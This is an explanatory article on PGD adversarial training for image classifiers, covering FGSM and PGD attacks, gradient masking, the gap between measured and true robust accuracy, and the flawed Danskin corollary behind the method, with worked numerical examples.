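# PGD adversarial training and obfuscated gradients: when robustness to attack is real and when it only looks real

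## What does it mean for a classifier to be robust, and why is it hard to measure?

Adversarial training is a method for making image classifiers resistant to pictures deliberately altered to cause mistakes. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that neural networks that label ordinary photographs correctly will mislabel them after changes too small for a person to see. Many defences followed, but Carlini, Athalye and colleagues wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that other researchers soon showed that most of the published ones did not work as claimed. The best-known defence that has held up trains the classifier on pictures altered by projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that changes a picture in several small steps. It is hard to establish whether this or any other defence works, because an attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the classifier's robustness.

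### The loss and its two gradients

An image classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, one for each colour of each pixel, and returns a score for each possible class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes such as cat and truck. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels and three colours, or 3,072 numbers. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is older and easier to classify. Image files usually store each number as an integer from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale these to run from 0 to 1, so a difference of 1 becomes 1/255.

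The loss, L(θ, x, y), measures how badly a network with weights θ does on an image x whose true label is y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the true class. It is near zero when that probability is near one, and it grows without limit as the probability falls toward zero.

Training changes the weights to lower the loss. It uses the gradient with respect to the weights, which lists how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. An attacker changes the image while the weights stay fixed, and so needs the gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓL. For CIFAR-10, this gradient has 3,072 entries. Each shows whether slightly increasing one pixel value would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients in a network, gives both efficiently.

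### What the attacker may do

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adversarial example as an input that is close to the original image under some measure of distance and that the classifier mislabels. Stating a threat model includes setting a maximum distance. Carlini and colleagues divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. On CIFAR-10, the attacker's goal is usually to cause any wrong label.

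The most common limit on an attacker's capability is the ℓ∞ limit, which allows each pixel value to change by at most ε. The images within this limit form the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around the original. This ball is a box, since each value has its own range of plus or minus ε. On CIFAR-10 the usual ε is 8/255, so each of an image's 3,072 values may go up or down by at most 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, and all of them may change at once. Some papers write this limit as 8 or 0.031. MNIST tests often allow an ε of 0.3, because the digits are nearly pure black and white and stay readable under much larger changes.

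Real attackers don't have to stay inside any such box. They can rotate a picture or put a sticker on a road sign. Carlini and colleagues concede this but defend the limit as a useful exercise, because a classifier that fails inside the box will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. So robustness inside the box is necessary for security but far from sufficient.

A white-box attacker has full access to the model, including its weights and any defence around it. A black-box attacker can only query the model, or develop attacks on a substitute that may also work on the target. Defence papers are supposed to assume a white-box attacker. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about its design except a replaceable key. A model that resists every white-box attack also resists every black-box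 attack, but one that resists black-box attacks may still be vulnerable to white-box ones.

### One signed step

The simplest white-box attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function replaces each positive entry of the gradient with +1 and each negative one with −1. Every pixel value therefore moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.

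A classifier with two inputs shows why this is sensible. Suppose it computes the score s = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.4 and answers "positive" when s is above zero. The input (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.1. Since its true class is positive, we can use −s as the loss. The gradient of this loss is (−2, 1) at every point, with signs (−1, +1). For ε = 0.1, FGSM lowers x₁ to 0.4 and raises x₂ to 0.6, which reduces the score to −0.2 and flips the predicted label.

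No other point in the box lowers the score more. The two inputs affect the score separately. Within its range, the first can lower it by at most 0.2 and the second by at most 0.1, and the signed step achieves both reductions. Geometrically, the loss is a tilted plane above a square, so it is highest at a corner, and the signs identify which one. Following the gradient itself, shrunk to fit the square, would move x₂ by only 0.05 and lower the score by 0.25 rather than 0.3.

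If ε is reduced to 0.03, the largest possible drop is 0.09, which leaves the score at 0.01, and the attack fails. For this classifier, the failure proves robustness because FGSM has already tried the worst allowed point.

Goodfellow and colleagues used the same reasoning to explain why small changes do so much harm. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the signed step moves the score by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even when ε is fixed. For a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255, the shift is about 96 times the average weight size. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the linear case on a logistic regression model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. FGSM finds the exact worst case for this model, as it does for the toy one.

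FGSM can fail when the loss is curved. Suppose that moving one input by δ changes the loss by δ − 20δ². The slope at δ = 0 is +1, so FGSM with ε = 0.1 moves to δ = 0.1, where the loss is lower than at the start. The loss peaks at δ = 0.025, which a search in smaller steps would have found.

Deep networks are apparently less linear than Goodfellow and colleagues supposed when they argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the networks it examined were less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one, which does not fit that explanation well. FGSM still fools most undefended networks, because it can succeed with any point in the box that the network misclassifies, even if it is not the worst one.

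### What a failed attack leaves open

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under a specified attack, so the figure depends on the attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a CIFAR-10 network that labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. With ε at 8/255, the same network scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% under PGD with twenty, because each attack searched more effectively than the last.

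True robust accuracy is the share of test images for which every point in the box gets the right label. An attack tries some of those points and returns one. If every point gets the right label, so does the one the attack returns. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and it can be much higher. All four figures above would be consistent with a true value of, say, 40%.

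Robustness is harder to prove than to disprove. A successful attack produces an image that anyone can check, but the defender has to show that no attack could succeed, and a failed attack doesn't show that. Ordinary accuracy is easier to measure because it is an average, which a few thousand random images can estimate fairly well. Robustness depends on the worst case, and random sampling is very unlikely to find a rare failure. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault.

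Robustness can be computed exactly for small networks. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, did this by solving an optimisation problem that accounts for every way the network's units can switch on and off. For one MNIST classifier at ε = 0.1, they found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none exists for the rest. Across the networks they tried, their method also found more adversarial examples than a strong gradient attack did.

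The computation needed for an exact check can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Verifiers that need less computation prove robustness for some images and leave others undecided, which gives a lower bound on the share of images that are robust. Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, report both lower and upper bounds. For one small MNIST network, a combination of verifiers could certify 36% of the images and the upper bound was 48%, so the true share is between the two.

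Most published robustness figures for CIFAR-10 are only upper bounds. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compiled results for 98 defended models, all tested at 8/255 with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. On average, the models correctly labelled 87.49% of unaltered images and 53.44% of images under attack. The most robust model reached 93.6% and 75.28%, so even that model fails on at least 24.72% of the test set under attack. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call robustness to small perturbations a "toy" problem that remains "largely unsolved".

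Running several attacks and counting an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds can only tighten the upper bound on robust accuracy, sometimes by a lot. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), a face classifier with a privacy defence kept 88.8% accuracy at ε = 0.031 under Square, a random search that is one of AutoAttack's four attacks, but 0% when all four were counted.

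### No adversarial example, or none found

When an attack fails, either the box contains no adversarial example or the search missed one. To measure how much an attack misses, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, defined obscurity as the gap between a model's true worst-case loss and the loss that the attack reaches. This gap can account for nearly all of a model's apparent robustness. One defence for ImageNet photographs, which filters out noise before classifying, had 75% accuracy under the kind of attack its designers had used and 0% under a stronger one.

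Simple arithmetic can sometimes show that a search for adversarial examples has missed some. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier could tell them apart.

Some searches for adversarial examples fail because of the software. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) scored attacks by how close they came to the best result from any attack tested. On CIFAR-10, a refined version of PGD scored 90.9% in one code library and 26% in another. Anyone who tested a defence with the second library would have overestimated the defence's robustness without making an obvious mistake.

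It is more troublesome when the attack's code is correct but the model's gradient is no help. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) called this gradient masking in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. To attack a classifier they could only query, they sent it synthetic images, trained a substitute network on its answers, and crafted adversarial examples on the substitute, whose gradients they could compute. When the target was a classifier hosted by the company MetaMind, it mislabelled 84.24% of these examples.

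They then tried the method on defended models, including an MNIST network they had trained on FGSM examples with ε = 0.15. At ε = 0.3, FGSM using the network's own gradients succeeded on 10.12% of the images, while examples crafted on the substitute succeeded on 38.54%. The attacker with less information did better, so the direct attack must have been missing adversarial examples. After training at ε = 0.3, both rates at that ε fell to around 1%, which Papernot and colleagues took as a sign that training against larger changes gives more genuine protection. The evidence was thin because both attacks took only a single step.

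Adversarial examples can exist even when the gradient doesn't point to them. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) attributes this to some defences flattening the model's output immediately around the training images. If the loss is constant until an input has moved by 0.05 and then climbs steeply, the gradient at the original image is zero. Its sign is also zero, so FGSM returns the image unchanged, even though the ε = 0.1 box still contains adversarial examples. A substitute model trained without the defence has no flat region, so its gradient can lead an attacker to them. Training may also look normal, because it uses the gradient with respect to the weights, which can behave normally even when the gradient with respect to the input is zero.

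Flatness is only one form of masking. A gradient can also be noisy, or large and pointing the wrong way. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) covers all of these by defining masking as a local gradient that does not usefully line up with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues reserve the term obfuscated gradients for masking that follows from how a defence is built. Masking remains a practical concern. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compared PGD with a gradient-free attack across a range of classifiers, and PGD was the stronger attack on all but one, whose gradient was masked.

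## How does adversarial training with projected gradient descent work?

PGD is an attack that defenders can also use in training. Adversarial training applies an attack to the training images while the network is still learning, and trains the network to label the altered images correctly. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues expressed this as a single optimisation problem and chose PGD as the attack, and their version became the standard.

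### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss L(θ, x, y) over the training images. In the objective of Mądry and colleagues, an attacker first alters each image by some amount δ, and training minimises the average loss on the results:

min_θ E[ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

E stands for the average over images and their labels. The inner problem, the max, is the attacker's task of finding the change to an image that raises the loss the most while the weights stay fixed. The outer problem, the min, is to find weights that keep this worst-case loss small on average.

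Ordinary and adversarial training can lead to different weights. Suppose that weights A give an image a loss of 0.1, rising to 3.0 at the worst point of its box, while weights B give it a loss of 0.4, rising to 0.6. A is better for ordinary training, which minimizes the loss on the original image, and B is better for adversarial training, which minimizes the loss at the worst point. With A, the model gives the true class a probability of 90% on the original image but only 5% at the worst point, compared with 67% and 55% with B.

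With weights B, the image gets the right label everywhere in the box. A cross-entropy below ln 2, about 0.69, means that the true class has more than half of the probability, so no other class can have a higher one. The objective is attractive mainly because, if the inner maximum is low enough, no attack within the limit can succeed, whatever its method.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, because the loss has many local maxima inside the box and no efficient method is certain to find the highest. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015) proposed nearly the same objective two years earlier in *Understanding Adversarial Training* and called the exact solution intractable in general. Training therefore relies on an approximate maximum, which weakens the guarantee because the attack may have missed a worse point. FGSM gives a crude approximation by solving the inner problem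 for a linear approximation of the loss, and PGD gives a better one.

### A PGD run by hand

PGD repeats a small FGSM step and recomputes the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns any point outside the box to the nearest point inside it. For an ℓ∞ box, as Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) explain in *Fast is better than free*, projection is clipping, which moves any value more than ε from its original back to the edge of its range. Attack code also keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1 so that the result is still an image. Despite its name, PGD increases the loss, because it performs gradient descent on the negative of the loss.

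Take an image with only two pixel values, x = (0.50, 0.20), with ε = 0.10 and α = 0.04. The first value may range from 0.40 to 0.60 and the second from 0.10 to 0.30. Suppose the gradient has the signs shown at each step:

| Step | Gradient signs | After the signed step | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (+, +) | (0.54, 0.24) | (0.54, 0.24) |
| 2 | (+, −) | (0.58, 0.20) | (0.58, 0.20) |
| 3 | (+, −) | (0.62, 0.16) | (0.60, 0.16) |

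Projection changes only the third point, whose first value had gone past 0.60. The second value rises and then falls because its gradient changes sign once the image has moved. FGSM would have used only the signs at the starting point and moved straight to (0.60, 0.30), leaving the second value at the wrong end of its range. If the signs stayed at (+, −), two more PGD steps would reach the corner (0.60, 0.10).

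This run started from the image itself, but Mądry and colleagues start from a random point in the box, which here might be (0.47, 0.26). Different starts can lead to different local maxima. A random start also helps against gradient masking. If the loss is flat immediately around an image, PGD started at that image gets stuck, as FGSM does, but a random start may fall outside the flat region. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) traces random starts to earlier work on attacking models with masked gradients.

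Using the sign of the gradient makes the step size easy to choose, since each pixel value moves by exactly α wherever its gradient isn't zero. The steps must add up to at least 2ε for a value that starts at one edge of its range to reach the other. For some of their tests, Mądry and colleagues used 100 steps of 2.5ε/100, a total of 2.5ε, which is enough to reach the edge of the box from any start and still move along it.

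### The training loop

PGD adversarial training repeats the following procedure for every batch of images:

1. Take a batch of training images and their labels.
2. Move each image to a random point in its own ε-box.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each altered image, and move every pixel value by α in the direction of its sign.
4. Clip each value back to within ε of the original.
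5. Do steps 3 and 4 a fixed number of times, K in all.
6. Compute the loss on the altered images with their original labels, and update the weights once.

The last step is an ordinary training step on unusual images. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) gives it as

θ ← θ − η · (1/N) Σ ∇_θ L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

where N is the number of images in the batch, η is the learning rate and δᵢ is the change that PGD found for image i. The weights stay fixed while PGD alters the images, and the altered images stay fixed while the weights change. The update therefore ignores the fact that a change in the weights would also change the worst δᵢ, a shortcut that has some support from a result in optimisation called Danskin's theorem.

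The attack always targets the network's current weights. A fixed set of adversarial examples made at the start would soon be out of date, because the network would learn to handle them and new weak points would appear elsewhere. Training uses each image many times, and the attack begins from a new random start each time, so Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in running PGD from several starts within one batch.

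Their batches contain only altered images, whereas earlier methods mixed original and altered images. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the losses on original and FGSM-altered images, and Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio altered 16 of the 32 images in each batch in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016).

### The original settings and results

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues set ε to 0.3 and ran 40 steps of size 0.01, which can move a pixel value by up to 0.4 within an allowed range 0.6 wide. For CIFAR-10, they set ε to 8/255 and ran seven steps of size 2/255, which can move a value by up to 14/255 within a range 16/255 wide.

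The MNIST network was small, with two convolutional layers and one large fully connected layer. After ordinary training, it labelled 99.2% of the unaltered test digits correctly, but only 6.4% under FGSM. After PGD training, it scored 98.8% on unaltered digits and 95.6% under FGSM. Its accuracy was 93.2% under one run of 40-step PGD and 91.8% under one run of 100-step PGD. With 20 random restarts of the 100-step attack, accuracy fell to 89.3%, counting a digit as correct only if the network labelled it correctly in every run.

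Mądry and colleagues also found that only three of the 32 filters in this network's first layer were in use, each with a single nonzero weight. The layer had become a set of thresholds that turn faint pixels into zeros. If a threshold is at 0.5 and an attacker can raise a black background pixel only from 0 to 0.3, the layer still outputs zero. The network learned these thresholds during training, without being designed to use them. When the researchers built similar features into a network by hand and skipped the adversarial training, simple PGD fooled it on every test image.

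A threshold can also mask gradients, because a pixel below it has no effect on the output and so has a gradient of zero. The researchers also tested the network against ℓ2 attacks, which limit the straight-line length of δ instead of its largest entry. They first reported good accuracy under PGD even for an ℓ2 limit of 4.5, at which the changes could confuse a person. In a revised version of the paper, they wrote that PGD had overestimated the robustness, probably because of the thresholds, and that an attack that uses no gradients reduced accuracy much more. So a network can resist attacks well under the limit it was trained for, and PGD can still give misleading results when the limit changes.

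The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 87.3% on unaltered images to 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. With ordinary training, the same network scored 95.2%, 32.7% and 3.5%. Adversarial training therefore lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about eight points. Mądry and colleagues called the result significant but "still far from satisfactory".

The drop in accuracy from FGSM to PGD means that, on at least a tenth of the test images, FGSM finds no adversarial example although the box contains one. In those boxes, the loss must curve enough that the gradient's signs at the original image point to the wrong corner.

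But the drop is also fairly small. FGSM alone lowers accuracy by 31 points, compared with 41.5 for 20-step PGD, so one gradient at the original image already gives an attacker most of the information needed. This is roughly what one would expect if the gradient isn't masked. By contrast, a network of the same design trained on FGSM examples scored 95.1% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD.

Two other results on the same network are consistent with this interpretation. A version of PGD that directly reduces the gap between the true class's score and the highest wrong-class score reduced accuracy to 46.8% after 30 steps, about the same as ordinary PGD. Images made by running PGD on an independently trained copy reduced accuracy only to 64.2%, so the attacker with less information did worse. Papernot and colleagues had found the opposite for their FGSM-trained network. The network's accuracy under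 the strongest possible attack could still be lower than 45.8%, since a different kind of search might find more adversarial examples.

### What it costs

The inner attack takes up most of the computing time. For each batch, ordinary training makes one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute its gradient. Each PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass, because every step changes the image and the next one needs a new gradient. The weight update needs one more pair. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a 2023 textbook, gives the total as T + 1 pairs for T attack steps. Training therefore takes about eight times as much computation with the seven steps used on CIFAR-10, and about 41 times as much with the 40 steps used on MNIST.

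Measured training times come close to this count. Shafahi and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network in 780 minutes with ordinary training and 5,418 minutes with seven-step PGD training, almost seven times as long. The ratio may be below eight because an attack step needs gradients only for the image, not for the weights.

Nearly four days on one graphics processor is tolerable for CIFAR-10, but the computation required was a barrier for ImageNet, which has much larger photographs. Shafahi and colleagues note that two earlier groups used 53 and 128 processors for adversarial training on ImageNet. Wong and colleagues later cut a seven-step run on CIFAR-10 to 69 minutes with a different network and general techniques for fast training, but those techniques also speed up ordinary training, so adversarial training remains slow by comparison. The extra computation is needed only during training;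 as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out, a finished PGD-trained network needs no more computation to classify a new image than any other network of its size.

### Why small networks fail

Mądry and colleagues repeated the training with networks of different sizes. On MNIST they began with a network that had two filters in its first layer, four in its second and 64 hidden units, and then kept doubling its size. Small networks that could learn to recognize digits by ordinary training ended up predicting the same class for every image after PGD training at ε = 0.3.

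This makes sense given the objective. A network that ignores its input and gives each of the ten digits about the same probability has a loss of ln 10, about 2.3, and no attacker can raise it. A network that makes confident predictions but can't keep them correct across the whole box risks a much higher loss. If a network is too small to do better, ignoring the input is its best option. Attacks can't reduce such a network's accuracy, but this robustness is useless because the accuracy is only about 10%.

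The researchers use a picture to explain why a robust classifier needs to be large. A straight line may be enough to separate two groups of points. But if each point becomes the centre of a square, and every square has to lie wholly on the correct side, the boundary may have to bend around the squares. A robust classifier has to represent that more complicated boundary.

On CIFAR-10 they compared a standard network with one whose layers were ten times as wide:

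| Network and training | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, ordinary training | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% | 0.0036 |
| Wide, ordinary training | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% | 0.0037 |
| Standard width, PGD training | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% | 1.11 |
| Wide, PGD training | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% | 0.0218 |

The training loss is measured on the images each network trained on. For the last two rows, PGD had altered those images. Extra width helped with both kinds of training, but without PGD examples it gave almost no protection against PGD.

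A training loss of 1.11 corresponds to a typical probability of about 33% for the true class, and the wide network's loss of 0.0218 corresponds to about 98%. The wide network had therefore learned to resist the seven-step attack on nearly all of its training images, but it resisted the same attack on only 50.0% of test images. Much of its robustness didn't carry over to new images, so a lack of capacity was no longer its main limit. Mądry and colleagues still expected larger networks to improve the results.

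### From one-step training to the standard baseline

Researchers began training on adversarial examples soon after discovering them. Szegedy and colleagues tried it, but each example required a slow optimisation, which made large experiments impractical. FGSM was fast enough to make them practical. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to train an MNIST network at ε = 0.25, and the error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The training also slightly lowered the error on unaltered digits, which was much of its appeal at the time. When the trained network misclassified an adversarial example, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

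Two groups formulated adversarial training as a min-max problem in 2015. In *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, Huang, Xu and colleagues let the attacker choose the worst change within a limit and trained against the result. Shaham and colleagues derived a similar procedure from robust optimisation, the study of decisions that must hold up under the worst case. Both groups used a linear approximation to find the worst change, so in practice the attack took a single step on each image. The 2017 objective of Mądry and colleagues already had precedents, and they themselves trace such formulations back to the statistician Abraham Wald.

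Kurakin and colleagues had already tested a multi-step attack, the basic iterative method, which is PGD without the random start. They trained an ImageNet network on one-step examples, and at ε = 8/255 its accuracy under the one-step attack rose from 27.2% to 74.5%. Under a multi-step version of the same attack, its accuracy was 3.0%, hardly better than an ordinary network's 1.8%. They also tried training on multi-step examples, but this took a lot of computation and didn't make the network robust. They suggested that much larger models might be necessary.

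The main contribution of Mądry and colleagues was to show that multi-step training could work. It isn't clear why they succeeded where the ImageNet attempt had failed. They used smaller images, random starts and batches made up entirely of altered images, and their CIFAR-10 network was wide for its task. Based on many PGD runs on the same images, they also argued that the inner problem was easier than earlier researchers had feared.

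They then invited other researchers to break their networks in two public contests, *mnist challenge* (2017) and *cifar10 challenge* (2017). They released the training code and network designs but kept the weights secret, and published a digital fingerprint of each weights file so that anyone could later check that the file had not changed. Contestants submitted altered versions of the whole test set. The best black-box entry for MNIST left the network with 92.76% accuracy, and no listed entry for CIFAR-10 reduced accuracy below 63.39%.

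Later in 2017 the organisers released the weights and began to rank white-box attacks, a much harder test of the model. On MNIST, the strongest standard attack initially reduced the model's accuracy to 89.62%, and the best entry, from August 2021, reduced it to 88.00%. These contests gave the claim support that most defences lacked, because outsiders with full access and a reason to succeed had tried to refute it.

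The method's reputation also grew because other defences failed. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke a series of published defences in 2018, PGD training was among the few that withstood their attacks. Shafahi and colleagues list ten other defences that build on PGD training or use PGD examples during training. In 2020, *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* described it as the preferred way to train robust models, and Wong and colleagues wrote that it "remains empirically robust to this day".

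PGD adversarial training is still the usual point of comparison. Yi, Lai and Li (2026), in *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training*, call the 2017 method "standard adversarial training" and report that their own variant takes 1.24 times as long to train. Their variant uses PGD examples for half of each batch and unaltered images for the other half, and it decides which images go in which half by the direction of the change that PGD found. It is meant to recover some of the accuracy on unaltered images that PGD training loses.

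## Why should training on PGD examples give real robustness?

PGD training depends on two claims. The first is that PGD comes close to the highest loss in each image's box; otherwise the training loss is a poor estimate of the worst-case loss. The second is that the weight update computed on PGD's altered images lowers that worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues supported the first claim with an experiment and the second with a theorem. The theorem turned out not to imply the second claim, although the method works anyway.

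### A hundred thousand starting points

PGD stops at whichever local maximum of the loss it climbs to. Mądry and colleagues tested how much the stopping point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random points in the same box, each time until the loss stopped rising. They reported results for five examples from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, using networks trained normally and networks trained with PGD.

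For each image, the final losses fell in a narrow range with no outliers, and they were much lower on the PGD-trained networks. But the runs ended at different maxima, which were about as far apart as random points in the box, with angles close to 90 degrees between them. Along a straight line from one maximum to another, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. The box therefore seems to contain many separate maxima with about the same loss.

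If that is right, it hardly matters which local maximum PGD reaches. Mądry and colleagues compared this to ordinary training, where a network's loss is thought to have many local minima with similar values, so gradient descent does well whichever one it finds.

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that relies only on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, will find much higher maxima of the loss than PGD does. A network that resists PGD would then resist all first-order attacks. Cryptographers make a similar restriction when they prove a system secure only against attackers with a realistic amount of computing time. Since first-order methods solve most optimisation problems in machine learning, Mądry and colleagues thought the conjecture covered all the attacks of the day.

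The experiment can't rule out rare, higher peaks, as they acknowledged. If only one starting point in a million leads to such a peak, 100,000 starts have a 90% chance of missing it. Such small fractions are common in high dimensions. A region half as wide as the box in each of 3,072 directions fills less than one part in 10⁹⁰⁰ of the box's volume. PGD only has to start somewhere from which the gradients lead into the region, so its chance of finding the peak is higher than that, but the restarts don't show how much higher.

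Tjeng and colleagues checked PGD on small MNIST networks against an exact solver that determines which images have adversarial examples. PGD with one random start was very successful when an image had an adversarial example close to it. Its success rate fell significantly on every network as the nearest adversarial example approached the edge of the box. PGD is therefore least reliable for images that the classifier comes close to protecting. Adversarial training probably makes such images more common, since it pushes adversarial examples farther from the original images.

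Small differences in loss between PGD runs can also matter. For about one test digit in forty, a single PGD run on the PGD-trained MNIST network ended at a point the network still classified correctly, although another run found one it misclassified. Similar losses are good enough for training, which aims to keep the average loss low, but they are less reassuring in a robustness test, where one misclassified point is enough for failure.

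### From the worst image to better weights

The outer problem is difficult for a different reason. The worst-case loss on one image, φ(θ), is the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over every allowed δ. Training requires computing how φ changes with the weights θ, but the worst δ may also change when the weights do.

Danskin's theorem, published in 1966, gives the answer if the loss is differentiable in the weights and its gradient is continuous. When the weights start to move in a direction h, the slope of φ is

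φ′(θ; h) = max over δ* of h · ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

where δ* runs over all the perturbations that are tied for the highest loss. If there is only one, φ has an ordinary gradient, equal to the gradient of the loss at that perturbation. A small enough change in the weights then leaves the same perturbation essentially the worst, so the update can treat the altered image as fixed, as PGD training does.

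In an appendix, Mądry and colleagues derived a corollary that also covers cases where several perturbations tie for worst. According to the corollary, a step against the weight gradient at any one worst perturbation lowers φ, provided the gradient isn't zero. They show that a step along the gradient raises φ and conclude that a step the other way must lower it.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because φ can have a kink. Cevher (2023) gives a counterexample in the lecture slides *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*. Let the loss be xδ, where x is the only weight and δ ranges from −1 to 1. The worst-case loss is |x|. At x = 0 every δ gives the same loss, and choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1. But moving x to −0.1 raises |x| by the same amount as moving it to +0.1.

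In this example x = 0 is already the best weight, so no step could have helped. It is more worrying when a good step exists but the gradient at a single worst perturbation does not give that step. Suppose a network has two weights, and two perturbations of an image, A and B, are tied with a loss of 1.0. The weight gradient is (1, 0) at A and (−2, 1) at B. To keep the arithmetic simple, let both losses be linear in the weights.

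If the attack returns A and the learning rate is 0.1, the weights move by (−0.1, 0). The loss at A falls to 0.9, but the loss at B rises by 0.2 to 1.2, so the worst-case loss goes up. A smaller learning rate makes the increase smaller but never turns it into a decrease.

A better direction uses both gradients. Weighting A by 0.7 and B by 0.3 gives (0.1, 0.3), the shortest of all their weighted averages. A step against it with the same learning rate moves the weights by (−0.01, −0.03) and lowers both losses to 0.99.

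*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) proves that the corollary is false. Even if the attack solves the inner problem perfectly, a descent step using the gradient at its solution can raise the worst-case loss, whatever the learning rate. Danskin's theorem itself still holds, since it involves all the perturbations tied for the highest loss.

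### Why the flaw may do little harm

Even if exact ties are rare, near-ties can cause problems for the outer minimization. When two perturbations have nearly equal losses, a step against the gradient at the one with the higher loss lowers φ at first, but a step of practical size may go far enough that the other then has the higher loss. The restart experiment found many separate peaks with nearly equal losses, so the evidence that PGD solves the inner problem well is also evidence of a difficulty in the outer one. In Cevher's talk on this work, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, perturbations found from different starting points also stay well apart but have similar losses.

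Latorre and colleagues proposed a corrected method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which finds several adversarial examples for each update. According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), it then looks for the best weighted combination of their gradients. On CIFAR-10, training was more stable than with PGD. Robustness also rose faster, but *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* reports this only for the early stages of training, on networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using their average and spread over the current batch.

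Most image classifiers use batch normalisation together with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. On such networks, PGD training still performed better than DDi, and Latorre and colleagues wrote that "current theory is unable to explain this". In lecture slides, Cevher concedes that the lack of guaranteed descent "does not seem to matter" in practice.

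The two-weight example suggests one possible reason. Suppose training continues after the bad first step, and the attack always returns whichever of A and B now has the higher loss. The worst-case loss stays between 1.0 and 1.2 for nine steps, then falls to 0.9 on the tenth. By then training has stepped seven times against the gradient at A and three times against the gradient at B, which matches the 0.7 to 0.3 ratio of the better direction. The weights therefore end up exactly where ten of the corrected steps would have taken them, even though individual updates raised the worst-case loss along the way.

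This works only if the attack switches to B when the loss there becomes higher. If it kept returning A, ten steps would bring the loss at A down to zero while the loss at B climbed to 3.0. The training log would not reveal this, because it records only the losses the attack found. So a weak attack seems more dangerous than the faulty corollary, at least in this example. Real networks have millions of weights and are not linear in them, so this two-number example is not a reliable model of them.

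Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that PGD finds only local maxima. They argued that one can shrink the allowed region until the local maximum is the highest point in it, then apply the theorem to the smaller region. At best, this shows that an update lowers the loss at the adversarial example PGD found. It doesn't show that the loss falls elsewhere in the box, including at B.

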